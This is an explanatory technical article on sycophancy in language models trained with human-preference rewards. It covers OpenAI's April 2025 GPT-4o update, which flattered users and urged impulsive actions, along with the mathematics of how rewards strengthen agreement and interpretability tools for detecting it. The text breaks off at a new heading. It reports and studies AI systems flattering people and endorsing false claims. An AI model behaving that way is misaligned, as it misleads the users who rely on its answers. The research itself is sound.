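# Rewarding helpfulness without rewarding agreement: attributing a scalar training reward to internal concepts

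## What the reward should and should not pay for

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a scoring system gives the whole answer a single number, called a scalar reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An answer may score well because it solves the user's problem or because it tells the user that they are right, and nobody can tell which from the reward alone. Training can therefore strengthen agreement along with helpfulness. The unwanted result is usually called sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

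### Training from preferences

The standard recipe has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of assistants. First, contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). Second, labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Third, the language model, now called the policy, wrote answers to further prompts, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy's weights to raise the reward model's scores. The ranking data covered about 33,000 prompts. The 31,000 prompts in the third step had no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers instead. In many later systems, an AI judge makes some or all of the comparisons.

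Most reward models turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers answer y to answer y′ on prompt x is

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the scalar reward. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The formula doesn't include the labeller's reasons. If labellers choose the supportive answer over the accurate one slightly too often, the reward model fits the data better by scoring support a little higher.

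Training then adjusts the policy to maximise its expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A smaller penalty allows stronger optimisation. Each update depends on an answer's advantage, which is its reward relative to the average for comparable answers. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely. Researchers often use best-of-N sampling to get the effect of optimisation without training the policy. They draw N answers and keep the one with the highest reward.

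### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, describes a reward that combines many signals with different weights. The company tries to capture, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had until then kept sycophancy down.

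The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback and calls the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". The two explanations are consistent, since a click after one reply is short-term feedback. But they are an early assessment, and neither account reports a training run without the click signal, so how much of the damage it caused is unknown.

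The tests before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison liked it, as one would expect if its fault was pleasing users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so it relied on the user data and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and started a full rollback on Monday.

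Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, allow behaviour problems to block a launch even when the metrics look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer an optional trial phase before some releases. For training, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to refine its training techniques and system prompts against sycophancy. Most of these measures are meant to catch sycophancy, but specifying a reward that does not produce it is harder.

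### Kinds of agreement, and the target

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines unwanted and warranted agreement by comparing the user's claim, the model's answer and the true answer. Suppose a user writes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. A reply of 5 is unwanted agreement, because it endorses a false claim. If the user had written 6, a reply of 6 would be warranted agreement. Flattery is separate from both. It is praise directed at the user, such as "You are brilliant", and can accompany a right or wrong answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues count only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested an answer, so that they don't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

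Other papers call roughly the same pair regressive and progressive sycophancy. The terms come from SycEval, a benchmark that challenges a model's answer and records whether the model moves from right to wrong (regressive) or from wrong to right (progressive). The match is imperfect because a move from wrong to right may be either a sensible response to a good argument or yielding to pressure that happened to favor the right answer, as *FIGS* (2026), a rival evaluation, points out. SycEval also grades only correctness, so a correct answer with undeserved praise passes.

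Many of the things people tell an assistant can't be checked the way arithmetic can. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into seven classes, including contested claims, claims of faith or value, and personal experiences that nobody else can check. It counts agreement as a failure when the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. By this definition, telling someone that their grief makes sense is not a failure. The paper counts strongly challenging a valid claim as a separate fault.

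**Once correctness and usefulness are fixed, agreement should make no difference to the reward.** On a factual question, the truth of the user's claim settles whether a correct answer agrees with it, so applying this rule means keeping the answer the same and varying the user's claim. If the correct answer to a sum is 6, a reply of 6 should get the same reward whether the user suggested 6 or 5, and a reply of 5 should get the same low reward in both cases. The reward should still allow for differences in usefulness, since a user who got the sum wrong may need an explanation that the other user does not.

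A toy reward shows why punishing all agreement misses this target. Suppose the model chooses between a correct answer and a false one, and gets 2 points for being correct and w points for agreeing with the user. The correct answer then leads by 2 + w points when the user is right and by 2 − w when the user is wrong, so its lead is the same in both cases only if w = 0. A positive w shrinks the lead when the user is wrong, and if w is above 2, the false answer scores higher. A negative w shrinks it when the user is right, and if w is below −2, the model scores higher by contradicting the user.

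Shapira and colleagues make the same distinction in their formal account. They measure agreement without regard to truth, count it as sycophancy only on prompts where the user's stance is false, and propose a penalty that applies only to those prompts. The drawback is that a person or classifier has to identify them.

### Agreement in human preferences

Human choices do not quite meet this target. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most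 predictive features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

The coefficient on matching beliefs measures nearly the same thing as w in the toy example, because the regression holds the other features fixed. But it depends on GPT-4's labels, and where GPT-4 misjudged truthfulness, the regression could have attributed to agreement some of the reward that was due to truthfulness.

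Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the error above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a stress test, since each endorsement was the best of 4,096 samples. Optimising against the same reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

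Newer work suggests that the human bias toward agreement is smaller and more local. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public comparison site) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset collected across five countries. It was often largest where the user's claim was valid, but there were exceptions, including a 23.4-point difference on false moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues infer that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters can prefer agreement for good reasons, yet a model trained on their choices can still learn the broader lesson that agreement is rewarded. Reward models do seem to learn something like this. Shapira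 and colleagues found that public reward models scored agreement above correction, on average, for roughly 30–40% of prompts that contained a user's error.

Preference training is also not the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three benchmarks on successive checkpoints of three open models. In all nine comparisons, the model had reached at least 92% of its later sycophancy score before preference training began, and preference training raised the score in only four. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, report that base models seldom abandon an answer because the user protests, whereas all the later checkpoints they tested show this behaviour. Base models gave way often in Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test, but both groups find the habit in place after supervised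 fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore usually starts from a policy that already agrees too readily, and a reward that is indifferent to agreement can reduce the habit only by giving low scores to wrong answers.

### Reading a concept from activations

Changing how a reward depends on agreement requires a way to find agreement inside a network. Language models and most reward models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector, often of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer computes a result from this vector and adds it back. The vector's values at a given layer are called activations. After the message about 18 − 12, the vector at the last token can hold information about the subtraction, the user's guess and the upcoming reply. In a reward model, a final weight vector called the reward head converts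 the last activations into the scalar reward.

A concept direction is a direction in this space along which a concept varies. The simplest way to find one is to take the difference between two mean activations, such as the mean over replies that endorse a user's wrong sum and the mean over replies that do not. The dot product of a new activation with this direction then indicates how much of the concept is present. Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream. A positive multiple makes the behaviour more frequent, and a negative one makes it rarer. Null-space projection removes only the activation's component along the direction.

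A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept in a model's activations. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a single layer on a reward model's activations to give sycophantic answers positive scores and so separate them from other answers. What such a probe can learn depends on its labelled examples. If the user is wrong about the sum in every example, every answer that agrees is also wrong, and a probe for agreement in general would fit those examples just as well as a probe for unwanted agreement.

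A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature has its own direction. The SAE is trained to reproduce the original activation while keeping most features at zero. People or another model then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. On the message about 18 − 12, one active feature might respond to subtraction and another to a user stating an opinion. These names are guesses from examples, and a feature may not exactly match the concept a developer cares about.

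Whether these tools can separate unwanted from warranted agreement depends on the layer. In the assistant model Qwen3-30B-Instruct, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for the two were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. Using a direction from an early layer would therefore remove both kinds of agreement, the same error as the negative w. The cleanest results come from simple facts and sums that the model knew, and from assistants rather than reward models, so a developer has to check the separation again in their own network.

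Developers can apply these tools in three ways. They can remove the concept of agreement from the reward model's activations or its score, so that the reward no longer varies with agreement. They can penalise agreement by deducting from each answer's reward an amount that grows with an internal signal, such as a probe's score. They can steer the policy during training by altering its activations or filtering its updates, so that training does not build the habit of agreeing into its weights.

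## How one reward number strengthens several concepts at once

### The advantage multiplies the whole gradient

PPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods. For a prompt x and an answer y, the simplest of them adds to the policy's weights a small multiple of

A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives this answer, the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that raises that probability fastest, and A is the advantage. In GRPO, a popular variant, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, as Zhang notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods.

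Suppose a user writes that 18 − 12 is 6, and the policy replies that they are right, since 18 − 12 = 6. The gradient for this reply includes a part that strengthens subtraction and a part that strengthens endorsing the user's figure, among others. The advantage A multiplies the whole gradient, so a larger A increases every part in the same proportion, and a negative A reverses every part. No value of A can therefore strengthen subtraction without also strengthening endorsement.

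Only differences between answers can separate the two. Imagine that the gradient of answer i is roughly hᵢu + aᵢv, where u is the direction in weight space that makes the policy more helpful, v is the direction that makes it more agreeable, and hᵢ and aᵢ are the amounts of each in the answer. The update from a group of G answers is then proportional to

Σ Aᵢ (hᵢu + aᵢv) = (Σ Aᵢhᵢ) u + (Σ Aᵢaᵢ) v.

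The advantages in a group sum to zero, so Σ Aᵢaᵢ equals G times the covariance of reward and agreement within the group. If all the answers agree with the user equally, the agreement term is zero. If higher-reward answers also tend to agree more, training strengthens agreement, even if the labellers did not intend it. Real gradients do not split so neatly, but the example shows that the information is in how reward and agreement vary together across answers, which cannot be seen from a single answer.

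Some methods try to assign credit more precisely by dividing the reward within the answer. PPO does this to some extent by training a second network to estimate the expected reward from each point in the text, so the advantage can differ from token to token. Researchers have proposed many finer schemes. One fits a linear regression to a reward model's hidden states to estimate what each token contributed. Another treats the segments of an answer as players in a cooperative game and gives each its Shapley value, the average difference it makes across all orders in which the segments could be added. Zhang collected 69 papers published from January 2024 to July 2026 and sorted them by the unit that receives the credit: a token, a segment, a step or turn, or one of several agents. None of these units is an internal concept. *SAEPO* (2026) comes closer by using a frozen SAE to work out the credit,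 but it still assigns that credit to tokens.

Token-level credit may help when agreement and substance appear in different parts of an answer, as when a correct calculation follows an undeserved "Great point!", but it can't help when one token expresses both. If the user correctly suggests 6 and the reply is just "6", that token answers the question and endorses the user's claim, so any credit it receives strengthens both correctness and agreement.

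### The covariance rule

The link between covariance and behaviour becomes exact in an idealised case. Suppose that training could set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. The policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀ is then

π_t(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(t R(x, y)) / Z_t(x).

Here R is the scalar reward, t is the strength of optimisation (the reciprocal of the weight on the penalty), and Z_t(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. At t = 0 the probabilities are unchanged. As t grows, probability shifts towards high-reward answers, until only those with the highest reward remain.

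Now take any attribute g of an answer, for example a score of 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. To find how the average of g changes with t, start from the logarithm of the policy, which is log π₀ + tR − log Z_t. The derivative of log Z_t with respect to t is the policy's current mean reward, E_t[R]. The log-probability of each answer therefore changes at the rate R − E_t[R], which is its advantage. Multiplying by the answer's probability gives the rate at which that probability changes, and weighting by g and summing over all answers gives

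d/dt E_t[g] = E_t[g · (R − E_t[R])] = Cov_t(g, R).

**The average of any attribute changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward** across the answers the policy currently gives to a given prompt. This is true whether or not the attribute caused the high reward.

Biologists know this relation as the selection part of the Price equation (1970), which describes how the average of a trait changes between generations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the full equation for language models and call the effect trait hitchhiking. They compare it to the long-tailed widowbird, whose females prefer males with long tails. Tail length therefore correlates with the number of descendants, even though experimentally lengthening a male's tail doesn't help him hold his territory. In a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers per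 prompt, they rewarded only a hidden quality score. A trait that correlated positively with quality became more common, and one that correlated negatively became less common.

### A worked example

The effect can be large even when the reward gives no weight to agreement. For example, a policy might give four kinds of answer to a prompt and receive a reward of 1 for being helpful and nothing for agreeing.

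| Kind of answer | Starting probability | Reward | After full optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and agreeing | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Helpful only | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Agreeing only | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, half of the answers are helpful and half agree, but 40% do both, compared with 25% if the two attributes were independent. The covariance of reward and agreement is therefore 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is the initial rate at which agreement rises. Agreement reaches 64% at t = 1 and 73% at t = 2. The rise slows because the covariance shrinks as unhelpful answers disappear, and agreement levels off at 80%. Best-of-N sampling has the same effect. Drawing four answers and keeping a helpful one if there is one raises agreement to 76%.

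This reward has w = 0 in the terms of the earlier toy example, so it meets the requirement that agreement make no difference once usefulness is fixed. Among helpful answers, the ratio of agreeing to non-agreeing ones is four to one both before and after training. Agreement rises only because helpful answers already agreed more often than unhelpful ones. Agreement can therefore rise even after a direct preference for it has been removed from the reward model, so a rise does not prove that the reward model favours agreement. A penalty on agreement could offset the covariance, but only with the drawback already described for a negative w.

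Whether the rise in agreement does harm depends on which claims the policy agrees with. Suppose the four rows instead pool many factual questions, the user's claim is true in 80% of them, and the policy answers correctly half of the time whether the claim is true or false. "Helpful and agreeing" then means confirming a true claim (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), "helpful only" means correcting a false one, "agreeing only" means endorsing a false one, and "neither" means contradicting a true one. The numbers are the same as in the table. If training optimises each question separately, agreement again rises to 80%, but the policy now agrees only with true claims, and agreement with false claims falls from 10% to zero.

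That good outcome requires the policy to learn which claims are true. The policy could instead learn the cruder habit of agreeing with every user. It would then be right 80% of the time, far more often than when it started, but it would endorse every false claim. The covariance rule does not predict which of the two a network will learn, because it assumes that training adjusts the policy on each prompt independently.

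### From labellers' preferences to more agreement

Shapira and colleagues use the rule to trace sycophancy from human comparisons, through the reward model, to the finished policy. They make the strong assumptions that the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, so only the labellers' preferences shape it, and that training reaches the tilted policy π_t exactly. For most of the argument, they also treat agreement as yes-or-no, again only on prompts where the user is wrong.

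Let p be the starting probability of agreeing on such a prompt. Let m₁ be the average of exp(tR) over the answers that agree, and m₀ its average over the answers that don't. Optimisation then changes the probability of agreeing by

p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z_t.

Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a policy that nearly always corrects the user, or nearly always gives in, will hardly change under moderate optimisation, since it seldom produces the alternative. When optimisation is weak, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The difference between these averages is the mean reward gap, which anyone with a reward model and a sample of answers can estimate.

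Under strong optimisation, the average score is a poor guide to how agreement will change, since exp(tR) gives most weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of change reverses as optimisation gets stronger. For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections score 0 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, and weak optimisation favours them. Beyond about t = 0.3, however, the rare high-scoring corrections get enough weight to push agreement below its starting level. Conversely, a few very persuasive endorsements of a false claim can win under strong optimisation even if the average endorsement scores badly. Best-of-N sampling is also sensitive to the highest scores. It changes agreement by N times the covariance between agreement and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the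 policy's answers that score no higher than the one in question, so a larger N puts more weight on the top-ranked answers.

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the labellers' preferences, the gap equals the average log-odds with which they prefer the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction with probability 0.6, and the other 10%, perhaps because they are dangerous, win with probability only 0.01. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds is slightly negative because the 10% that almost always lose lower the average more than the other 90% raise it. If the preferences do not fit the formula, the sign of the gap is certain only when the labellers' bias exceeds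 a bound on the fitting error.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since a user who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. If they are right, ratings from ChatGPT users, who judge replies to their own messages, would be a riskier training signal than ratings from independent labellers.

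#### What the experiments found

The experiments concern the second half of this chain, from reward to behaviour. The prompts came from a public sycophancy benchmark in which a user suggests a wrong answer or asks "Are you sure?" after the model has replied. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues sampled 128 answers, half from a model told to support the user and half from a model told to put accuracy first. They scored the answers with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The share of prompts on which agreement scored higher, reported earlier as 30–40%, was similar across the three model sizes.

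They then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N sampling with a different model as the policy. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. So the gap measured on one model's answers predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall in another's, which is the most useful result for checking a reward model before training.

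The size of the gap is less certain, because answers written under an instruction to support the user differ from accurate ones in more than agreement. They may be warmer, longer or less hedged, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment. The four-answer example has the same ambiguity, since its agreeing answers average 0.8 and the rest 0.2 even though the reward gives no value to agreement. When a prompt contains a false claim, a positive gap is a problem whatever its cause, but it does not show which feature of the answers a developer should correct. At least one prompt contained no false claim, since the user suggested blue as the answer to "What is your favorite color?". There is less evidence about actual reinforcement learning. One published PPO-trained model was more sycophantic than the model it started from, which is consistent with the theory but could have other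 causes.

#### The proposed correction

Shapira and colleagues ask for the smallest change to the trained policy that keeps unwanted agreement from rising above its starting rate. They measure the size of the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The solution is the penalty on agreement with false claims mentioned earlier, and its size is

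λ(x) = max{0, (1/t) log(m₁ / m₀)}.

Subtracting λ multiplies m₁ by exp(−tλ), which brings it down to m₀ and stops the drift. At t = 1, an m₁ twice as large as m₀ requires a penalty of about 0.69 reward points. If m₁ is already below m₀, the penalty is zero. Computing a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation at scale, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with false claims, which holds the starting rate only on average.

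The proof guarantees only that training does not increase sycophancy. A policy that endorses false claims 40% of the time before training may still do so afterwards, and Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy was already present before preference training. The proof also assumes that a detector of agreement is available, but a real detector makes systematic errors that a policy can learn to exploit. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with the correction, so its advantage over cruder penalties has been shown only mathematically, for the idealised case.

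### Where the rule stops holding

A real network cannot adjust each answer separately, because all answers depend on the same weights. To a first approximation, an update with learning rate η changes the log-probability of an answer y to a prompt x by

η Σᵢ Aᵢ ⟨∇ log π(y | x), ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)⟩,

where the sum runs over the answers in the training batch, including answers to other prompts, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. In the idealised case an answer's own advantage determines its fate. Here an answer can become more likely because its gradient overlaps with those of other answers that scored well. Confirming a true claim and endorsing a false one probably overlap a good deal, at least in networks where the two kinds of agreement share a direction.

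Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a group-based method like GRPO. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

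When the covariance rule is applied only to questions with a wrong suggestion, it predicts that the network will follow suggestions less often, because following a wrong one never earns a reward. Instead, following suggestions became nearly universal. Across all the training questions, suggestions were right half of the time, which was more often than the small model's own arithmetic, so the network learned to follow them everywhere. This is the cruder habit from the pooled example, and it arose even though the reward did not favour agreement. The effect may well be weaker in a larger model that can do the sums, because it has less to gain from the shortcut.

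Soubki and colleagues report that their equation accounts closely for the change they measured. The equation reads

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs],

where T is the average level of a trait, s is the trait score of an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before it. The close fit is less surprising than it sounds, because ω already contains the effect of the update. The equation is exact by construction and describes a change after the fact. Predicting the change requires replacing ω by something known in advance, such as the reward, and with shared weights that substitution can give the wrong sign.

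The second term matters to anyone who tracks agreement inside the network. Whether a text agrees with the user doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it, so Δs is zero for scores based on text. But a probe's reading of the same text can change during training because the network starts to represent agreement along a different direction. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem by training only the layers above the one they measured, which most developers would not want to do.

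Even so, reward covariances can forecast real training runs quite well over short stretches. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained copies of a reward model to give higher or lower rewards for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before any reinforcement learning with the edited copies, they sampled answers from six partly trained 1.7-billion-parameter policies and computed each feature's covariance with the change in reward, prompt by prompt. For 20 combinations of edit and feature, the forecast had the same direction for all six policies, and all 20 forecasts were right after 200 steps of training. With a fitted scale for each feature, the covariances explained 82% of the measured change in formatting and length. These figures exclude two of the eight edits, which made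 answers run to the length limit. The researchers had planned this exclusion in advance.

A second forecast used only the features whose value the edits had changed and the covariances between them, and it explained 50%. Most of the gap between the two forecasts came from length. Nobody intended to reward longer answers, but they contained more formatting and could score higher under the edited reward models. A list of the concepts a reward model rewards therefore only partly predicts what training will strengthen. Covariance with the whole reward predicts this better because it includes effects that are not on the list.

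The forecasts also had a limited range. Wang and colleagues used the same method to rank edits by their effect on the gap between the trained reward and the scores of two stronger reward models, a sign of over-optimisation. The predicted ranking was almost right over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the order of the designed edits had reversed, though three realistic upgrades of the reward model kept their order. The policy had changed, so the covariance measured at the start no longer described its answers. When they varied the weight on the drift penalty, the policy also settled at about half the change implied by the idealised optimum. None of these runs measured agreement, so the range of forecasts about it is unknown, but a developer who relies on a covariance should at least measure it again as training proceeds.

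### Splitting a gradient into features

The covariance needs a score for each attribute, so somebody has to decide in advance what to measure. An SAE offers a way to look for the unexpected ones. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by a company that builds interpretability tools, breaks down the gradient from a single piece of text. For an SAE feature k, the attribution is

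(1/L) Σᵢ fᵢₖ (dₖ · Gᵢ).

The sum runs over the L tokens of the text. Gᵢ is the gradient of the training objective with respect to the residual stream at token i, dₖ is the direction of the feature, and fᵢₖ is how active the feature is there. The dot product of Gᵢ and dₖ measures how much the objective would improve if the residual stream moved slightly along dₖ. Weighting by activation concentrates the result on features that are active in the text. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.3 at one token out of ten, and is inactive elsewhere, its attribution is 2 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.06.

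Goodfire applies this to a text in which the model does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. The attribution list contains features for both, along with incidental ones such as "encouraging and positive language" and transitional phrases that begin with "So". Ordinary training cannot strengthen some of these features without the others. According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not solve the problem, because the model learns the style another way.

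In reinforcement learning, the advantage multiplies every entry on the list by the same number, so the ranking of features by size within one answer is the same whatever the reason for the reward. The list shows what an update might strengthen, but not why the answer scored well. We learn more by multiplying each answer's list by its advantage and adding up the results for a group of answers. Features that occur equally in good and bad answers then tend to cancel out, and those that covary with the reward remain.

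A feature associated with high reward can still be misinterpreted. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on high-reward and low-reward reasoning from GRPO and looked for features that distinguished the two. Most of the features they found reflected the form of the completion rather than the quality of the reasoning, and an ordinary SAE trained without the rewards did not separate the two groups at all. A feature labelled "agreement" could likewise be associated with reward because it tracks length, warmth or a confident tone. Researchers can check for this by comparing answers that differ in agreement and as little else as possible.

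The formula gives a feature that is inactive on a text an attribution of zero, even if training on that text would eventually activate it. It also uses the gradient with respect to activations, while training changes weights, so a high attribution suggests that a concept will grow stronger but does not measure by how much. Goodfire calls the method "somewhat hacky" and gives no figures on how well the attributions predict what a model learns.

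## Naming what preference data and decomposable reward models reward

Splitting a gradient into features shows what an update might strengthen, but only after the reward has been computed. Developers can look for agreement earlier, in the comparisons a reward model learns from. They can also build the reward model so that its score is a sum of named parts.

### Finding features in preference data

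Sharma and colleagues had to choose their 23 features before testing them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents WIMHF, a method that finds the features and then tests them.

WIMHF uses an embedding model to convert each answer into a vector that reflects its meaning. For each comparison, it subtracts answer B's vector from answer A's. It then trains a separate SAE on these differences for each dataset. Each SAE has only 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when A has more of the feature and negative when B does.

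GPT-5 then reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes in a short phrase what distinguishes the answers. To check the phrase, a smaller model marks which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to people's choices:

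P(A preferred) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ).

Here zⱼ is the value of feature j for the pair, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Movva and colleagues convert βⱼ into a change in win rate. In Chatbot Arena, for example, when two answers are equally long, the one with more headings, lists and bold text wins 19 percentage points more often than the other.

For agreement, the coefficient βⱼ is closer to the covariance between agreement and reward than to w in the toy reward. The regression takes one feature at a time and holds only length fixed, so the coefficient would include credit for accuracy, warmth and anything else that tends to accompany agreement.

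#### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets: hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, PRISM (conversations about values and contested topics), votes on Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF (comparisons about safety) and the preference data used to train Tulu 3, an open model.

They measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random pair that A won above a random pair that B won, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over five of the datasets, the SAE features improved on guessing 67% as much as a fine-tuned reward model did, and 84% as much as the full embeddings did. An earlier workshop abstract, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, likewise reported that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal in the embeddings.

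Results varied widely around this average. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on hh-rlhf. Sharma and colleagues found that, in hh-rlhf, matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred.

#### Features close to agreement

None of the features that WIMHF found is agreement with the user. The closest ones concern encouragement, optimism and criticism.

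| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that omits critique | +12 | 10% |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 | 18% |
| PRISM | Generic emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 | 11% |
| Reddit | Direct answers that do not redirect, defer or challenge the premise | +1 | 19% |
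| hh-rlhf | Affirmation or good wishes | 0 | 11% |
| hh-rlhf | Substantive advice instead of brief, enthusiastic affirmation | +6 | 23% |

Movva and colleagues also had a model compare 10,000 pairs per dataset on a feature they call anti-sycophantic, meaning a critical stance that emphasises harms. Reddit users preferred this stance, but Community Alignment's annotators did not. However, a response can criticise a plan or a product without contradicting the user, who may share the criticism.

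The method could easily miss agreement. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness might dominate the choices and the embeddings probably don't encode it. The remaining data therefore provide little evidence about whether people reward endorsement of false claims. The SAE also takes only the answers as input, while agreement depends on what the user said too. Adding information about how prompt and answer interact hardly improved prediction on average, but it raised the AUC on hh-rlhf from 0.647 to 0.674. Agreement may explain part of that gain, but so may relevance and correctness, which also depend on the prompt.

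A dataset can reveal a preference for agreement only if its paired answers differ in how much they agree with the user. Movva and colleagues call such differences measurable preferences, as opposed to the expressed preferences in the labels. The first two steps of WIMHF need no labels, so a developer can check which preferences a set of answer pairs could measure before paying anyone to label the pairs.

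A named feature can also be rewarded or punished for an unexpected reason. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowers an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that these answers lost because they went off topic. Users asked for advice on formal clothes or building a website, and the losing answers turned to renting clothes or to servers that run on renewable energy. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

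#### Relabelling the data

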